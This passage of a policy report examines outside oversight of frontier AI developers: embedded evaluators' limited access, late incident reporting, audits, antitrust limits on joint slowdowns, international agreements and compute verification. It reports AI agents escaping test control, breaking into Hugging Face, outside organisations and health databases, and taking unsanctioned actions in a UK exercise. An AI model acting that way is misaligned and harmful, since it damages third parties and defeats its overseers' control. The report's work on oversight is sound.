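| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

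METR's new work at OpenAI concerns a single training run, the company's largest round of reinforcement learning so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

### How far this is from an employee's access

An employee can usually read the company's internal messages and ask a colleague what went wrong last week. thezvi reports that OpenAI's evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and can speak only to certain people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose the staff whom Apollo can interview, and in many cases approves each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

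Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find evidence of it in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule keeps gossip from being published as fact, but it also makes embarrassing stories easy to keep out of a report.

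The most serious shortfall is that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Their research on OpenAI's models is useful, but it does little to show whether the company keeps its promises.

OpenAI calls this a first phase and says further assessments will follow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to source code, training data and discussions with the responsible engineers. This is much more than evaluators usually got a year earlier. Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better, but they don't give METR the access an employee has either. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have fallen short of the full promise, largely because they want to protect their intellectual property.

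### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). The daily work may be similar, but American bank examiners have much more power. They work for government agencies and have a legal right to see a bank's records. Their agencies can order the bank to change its practices and can remove its managers. The bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. METR has none of these powers, but it can publish, while examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential.

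Even examiners with legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. An AI evaluator who finds a problem can't force anyone to fix it, so publishing the findings matters even more.

AI evaluators are also fewer than bank examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and methods built on decades of experience. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 records of their work each day, and six evaluators each read 50 of them at random, or 0.3% in total.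 If ten of each day's records showed serious misbehaviour, the evaluators would come across one about once a month.

AI can read the rest of the records, but not very reliably yet. METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Evaluators would get more from their time by choosing which records to read, such as those from the weeks when the company changed its monitoring system.

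### Who pays and who appoints

The developers appoint the evaluators, and there is no common rule about who pays. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, while nonprofits would use their own money in the pilots Anthropic has discussed with them. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture's evaluators would be criticising an important business partner of their employer if they wrote a damning report.

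In September a group of evaluators published an open letter with minimum conditions for this work, and more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. The evaluators wanted independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and said that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would fail the last condition. Goodfire is harder to judge, because thezvi says its work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI but also relays a report that it turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for over $5 billion.

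Nonprofits that take no money from developers still depend on them for access. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents shaped some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting it (Reuters). This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the evaluators themselves. An evaluator with a legal right to return wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

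Having an independent body appoint the evaluators would help more than changing who pays them. If a public agency assigned evaluators and rotated them every few years, a developer could pay the whole bill without gaining much influence over them.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies reasonably fear that an evaluator could take their training methods to a competitor, for example from Anthropic to OpenAI, and that every extra person with access gives hackers and spies another way in. A stolen model would also be a safety problem, because the thief could remove its safeguards.

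But the information a developer keeps secret is often the evidence an outside checker needs. For example, Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture with METR. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, that design would be among the most important facts about the model's safety. METR would probably notice that there was less reasoning to read, but might not be able to find out why.

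Several answers are already in use or under discussion. OpenAI's pilot gave the researchers company devices that never left the building, which deals with many of the security risks at little cost. According to Reuters, the companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once, and having employees watch the evaluators. The bar is sensible, though it would be hard to staff evaluations under it in a field with so few qualified people. Having employees watch would protect secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise her manager with a colleague in the room. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

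Anthropic's redaction terms for METR seem about right. The company can remove narrow categories of information but can't veto a conclusion, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. A law could also give a regulator the full text and the power to settle disputes, so that someone with authority would know what the public version left out.

### Late reports of incidents

Developers often disclose their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers have discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests dated back to April, which is at least 91 days before the announcement.

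A reporting deadline would shorten only part of such a delay, because it runs from when the developer learns of the incident and doesn't speed up detection. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and ended on 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, and a 15-day rule like California's would have required one by 4 August.

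A duty to look for incidents could have led to earlier reports. Suppose developers had to check the network records of every high-risk test within two days of its end and report any incident within three days of finding it. If OpenAI's test ended with the attack, the company would have had to finish checking by 15 July and report by 18 July, two days before it found out about the attack. In Anthropic's case, the same rules would have limited the delay to five days after each test, assuming the checks worked.

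Victims also need to know about break-ins. California alleges that OpenAI's agents got into government databases of sensitive health information. Federal privacy rules generally give organisations that hold health records up to 60 days to tell the people affected, but this period also starts at discovery. If a developer knows about a break-in and the hospital doesn't, patients have to wait for the developer to tell the hospital and then for the hospital to tell them.

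On 16 September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard, OpenAI answered subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the state is right, even a prosecutor with a subpoena can struggle to get the records, and a voluntary disclosure policy won't be enough.

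### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a problem long before any evaluator does. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In June, OpenAI praised the whistleblower protections in the state laws.

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list embedded evaluators. An engineer who tells METR about a broken safeguard may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, although METR is more likely to understand the problem.

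This gap may already matter. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who aren't sure will probably say less. A legislature could fix this quite easily by adding approved evaluators to the list of people staff may tell.

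### Audits and government testing

Auditors answer a set question at a set time, so an audit needs fewer people than a permanent team. METR did several such reviews in the first half of 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's agents, and others reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In June, Amodei and Anthropic proposed requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

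But AI auditors have no equivalent of accounting standards, so two auditors examining the same developer may choose different tests and different definitions of a pass. Developers also influence the result. OpenAI, for example, lets outside assessors publish detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Checking for mistakes is useful, but the company shouldn't have the final say on what counts as a mistake.

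Government testers don't depend on a developer for their income, and they can use secret intelligence. The American testing centre, CAISI, has found flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre's staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf. The staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a trick on the AI itself, the attack worked about half the time.

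The UK AI Security Institute has tested models in more realistic conditions. ComplexDiscovery reports that in one exercise the institute deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. No model escaped, and the institute found no harm outside the exercise.

Both bodies test models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline. OpenAI wants Congress to require the American centre to evaluate the most capable models. The centre would need far more money to do this well. It gets about $10 million a year, while the British institute has reported a budget of £66 million, more than eight times as much, even though nearly all of the leading developers are American. At $400,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, $10 million would cover 25 specialists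 and leave nothing for computers.

Developers could easily pay for more. A 0.1% levy on one company's annual turnover of $40 billion would raise $40 million a year, four times the centre's budget. That money could pay for the centre's own tests or for resident evaluators whom the company didn't choose.

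## Could the rules bind competitors and other countries?

No international agreement limits how fast companies or countries may develop AI. Competition law may forbid American developers from agreeing on a limit among themselves. Governments could impose one together, but so far they have promised little more than talks. A law in one country would help, but developers that obeyed it could fall behind foreign competitors that it didn't bind.

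### Why each developer keeps going

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table scores each outcome out of 10, with A's score first. (The scores are invented.)

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| A races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together. But if B slows down, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 4 each.

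In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A large enough penalty changes the result. If the expected penalty for racing is 3.5 points, A gets 6.5 by racing alone and 0.5 by racing against B, so slowing down is better whatever B does. The expected penalty has to exceed 3 points, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty itself must exceed 6. An expected penalty of 2.5 points would work only if the companies trusted each other to slow down, because A would still race if it thought B was racing.

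Reliable checking can deter cheating even without a penalty. Suppose the companies earn these scores every month for a year, and both race as soon as one catches the other cheating. Honest companies earn 96 points each over the year. A company that cheats from the start and gets caught after three months earns 66. It would earn more than an honest company only if it hid the cheating for more than eight months. Checking works much less well near the end of an agreement, when little time is left to respond. It fails completely if a few months of secret work would give the cheater a superintelligence that nobody could compete with.

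According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks developers already have a strong reason to be careful because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. If he is right, the 10 in the table is too high. His argument is a good one for faults that customers notice, but the July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test of something no customer had bought.

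### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output.

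Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and tells other developers, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but there is little reason to expect anyone to pause. A contract that requires everyone to pause carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop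 another company's work. The commitments and checks that make a pause reliable are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

Some competition lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. He may be right, since an industry that causes a disaster could produce very little afterward. But the companies would have to prove this in court, possibly after years of litigation, and a company that lost would owe private plaintiffs three times their damages.

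Sharing information about dangers carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in 2014 the federal agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and similar reasoning probably applies to sharing information about many AI risks.

| What the developers do | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks or flaws in their models | Generally lawful if they don't share prices or business plans |
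| Test models together but set their own timetables | Usually lawful |
| Slow down separately, without an agreement | Lawful |
| Let a shared auditor's findings pause all of them | Uncertain |
| Agree to delay their models or cap their abilities | Possibly illegal whatever the reason |

Agreeing not to exceed a safety standard can be illegal too. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. AI developers that set a common minimum for safety should therefore leave each company free to exceed it.

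### What government approval would change

In September, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

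OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a slowdown, so OpenAI's statement doesn't settle whether an agreement to slow down would need a waiver. The article adds that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed protecting companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The proposal had reportedly gone into the annual defence bill. As described, it wouldn't protect an agreement on the pace of AI development.

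The agencies could also publish guidance. aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. But neither guidance nor a favourable answer would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

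As Felstead explains, a law that required developers to stop at set thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. This is a strong argument for Amodei's proposed legislation over a private deal. But an American law wouldn't protect a separate deal from European competition law if the deal affected customers in Europe.

### What governments have agreed so far

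| Initiative | What is agreed | What its supporters hope for | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposed international authority, 2023 | Nothing | Inspections and limits on the most powerful systems | Nothing |
| UN Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Nothing | Wider support for keeping AI under human control | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Early warnings and shared testing methods | No published duty to report any particular incident |
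| Manchester compact, November 2026 | Nothing yet | A G20 agreement on four safeguards by November 2027 | Nothing |

OpenAI's 2023 proposal, the most ambitious of these, would have created an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power would face audits, safety tests and limits on deployment. Companies could start by following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The authority would deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

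Nuclear inspections are a less encouraging model for AI than they sound. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they choose. The agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where each of the five can veto action. An AI authority with these terms would be of little use, because the countries it most needed to inspect could refuse.

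The same vetoes limit what the Security Council can do about AI itself. Altman and Amodei briefed it on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman said developers shouldn't train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. The briefing doesn't commit anyone to that. A Council resolution can bind every UN member, but the United States or China could veto it.

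In the same week, Finland and Norway presented a declaration on human control of frontier AI at the UN General Assembly. It proposed a system of global oversight and won the support of 22 countries, including Australia but not the United States or Britain, according to the Armenian outlet Mitk.am (2026).

### The American–Chinese channel

The White House announced the dialogue with China in late September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides were due to meet by November. The announcement didn't specify when the communication channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*.

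The channel apparently still wasn't finished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but the article on his speech mentions no results from the talks.

A working channel could still be very valuable. If an American company's agents accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. Washington might prevent retaliation by admitting the accident early and sharing records that Chinese engineers could check.

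The US government would first have to know about the accident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries need domestic rules that make large developers report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, although the FRONTIER Act would create one. Even a perfect channel would have carried no warning for the first week after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

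Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results. China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits.

### The Manchester compact

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a compact at the summit Britain will host in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards. People should be able to intervene when AI systems go wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should assess them, and AI should benefit the public. None of the four limits how capable AI systems can become or how fast they are developed.

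Few people know what the compact will look like, and it would need the consent of the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. One senior figure familiar with the discussions suggested starting with a "coalition of the willing".

The G20 usually produces statements rather than treaties, and the AI principles it adopted in 2019 were explicitly non-binding. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) found no language of race or rivalry about AI in 71 official G20 documents and took this as evidence that countries can cooperate. This is weak evidence, because governments can compete over AI while their diplomats avoid describing it that way.

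Still, voluntary international standards sometimes become law. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 backed stricter standards for how much capital banks must hold, and many governments wrote them into national rules. The Manchester compact could work the same way if it were precise enough for legislators to copy. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which would be a useful start.

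American opposition is a more serious obstacle than the lack of a treaty. The United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit, and the other members adopted a declaration over its objections (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). They could adopt a compact the same way, but without the United States it would leave out most of the leading developers. Countries can partly overcome this by making compliance with their rules a condition of selling AI to their citizens, as the EU does, but that doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

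The timetable is also slow, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that the institute wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

### How inspectors could check a training run abroad

If countries agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 operations, the level at which the American state laws start to apply, inspectors could look for the evidence that projects of this size leave. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so 30,000 of them would need about 96 days to reach that limit. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 42 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes.

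Governments could start by counting chips. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so a register could track each chip from the factory to a data centre, though some could go missing on the way. Lau and colleagues describe how American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had smuggled restricted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are. But China also makes its own chips, which foreign governments can't count from Nvidia's records.

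Tracking energy use can reveal a large undeclared data centre, although someone could hide 42 megawatts of computing in a factory's ordinary consumption. It can't reliably show whether the chips are training a model or serving millions of customers, because both use a lot of electricity.

Inspectors would have to visit data centres. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would also keep a log of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of it to see whether the records matched. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 10% of the chips were being used to break the rules, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time, but that would rise to 61% if only 1% were. Sampling declared chips also wouldn't reveal a secret data centre.

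These methods aren't ready for use between countries that distrust each other. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating without learning military or commercial secrets, and both governments have to trust the equipment. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on this technology now, so that an agreement is possible if it becomes necessary. This seems clearly worthwhile, since the research costs little compared with a data centre and doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

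Better algorithms make a limit on computing power harder to enforce each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match the result of a 10^26-operation training run two years later with an eighth of the computing power, or about 3,750 chips and 5 megawatts. To keep capability constant, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 10^26 to about 1.25 × 10^25 operations over those two years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller projects. AI-assisted research could make algorithms improve even faster.

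Once a model is openly released, no inspector can recall the copies. A company could also start from a published model and improve it with a training run far below the limit. An agreement could count the operations used to train the original model toward that limit too. But a country outside the agreement could still release a model that the members had agreed not to build.

### Do export controls help or hurt?

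Amodei argues that stricter chip export controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to be careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that China's Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

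If those figures are roughly right, controls matter a great deal. But Chinese developers have stayed close, partly by using smuggled chips and partly by renting chips in other countries. American policy has also been inconsistent. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. If they all performed like H100s, they could support about 29 of the training runs described above at once. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main model involved. In November the department also moved to restrict the renting of chips abroad.

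Critics argue that controls make China less willing to agree to anything. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind the controls, that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* says Amodei has encouraged talk of an arms race abroad while emphasising safety at home. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down was meant to keep China behind. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would make a future agreement harder to verify.

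The September summit counts against the stronger version of this argument, since the two countries agreed to talk while many controls were in force. Controls can also give China a reason to negotiate, because Washington could offer to relax them in return for inspections. It couldn't make that offer if it had already allowed the chips to be sold without conditions.

For this reason, a permanent ban may be a mistake. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill, would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A president couldn't then offer Beijing those chips without a new act of Congress. A better law would keep strict controls in place but let the president relax them if China accepted verified limits. Such controls could give American developers several months for safety work, but a slowdown of several years would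 still need China's agreement.

### Who else would share in the gains?

OpenAI's April paper proposes repairing American social insurance and creating a public wealth fund for American citizens. Suppose an AI model made by OpenAI replaces 10,000 call-centre workers in Manila. The Philippines loses their wages and the taxes on them, while the profits go to an American company. None of the paper's main economic measures would help those workers.

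The sums under discussion would do little for people in other countries. A 5% stake in OpenAI that paid out 4% a year would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people about 34 cents annually. The windfall clause could eventually raise much more for people everywhere, but no large developer has signed it.

Other countries could tax AI companies on sales to their residents, as several European countries already tax large digital companies. But the United States has pressed governments to drop such taxes. Canada abandoned its own in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Poorer countries would probably find this pressure harder to resist.

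At the 2025 G20 summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI and warned that technology was concentrating opportunities and resources in a few hands. He asked for "all-inclusive prosperity", but Mohan's report mentions no fund or tax to pay for it. Burnham's fourth safeguard, that AI should benefit the public, leaves unclear which public should benefit.

Some countries may also join an agreement only if they share in the gains. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could offer cheap access to advanced models, or a share of the profits, to countries that let inspectors in and refuse to host unregulated developers.

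But they would want assurance that the access would last. Mitk.am reports that in September the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American testers had cleared them. If Washington can delay access for one of its closest allies, a country that had closed its own AI projects might prefer money, or chips on its own soil.
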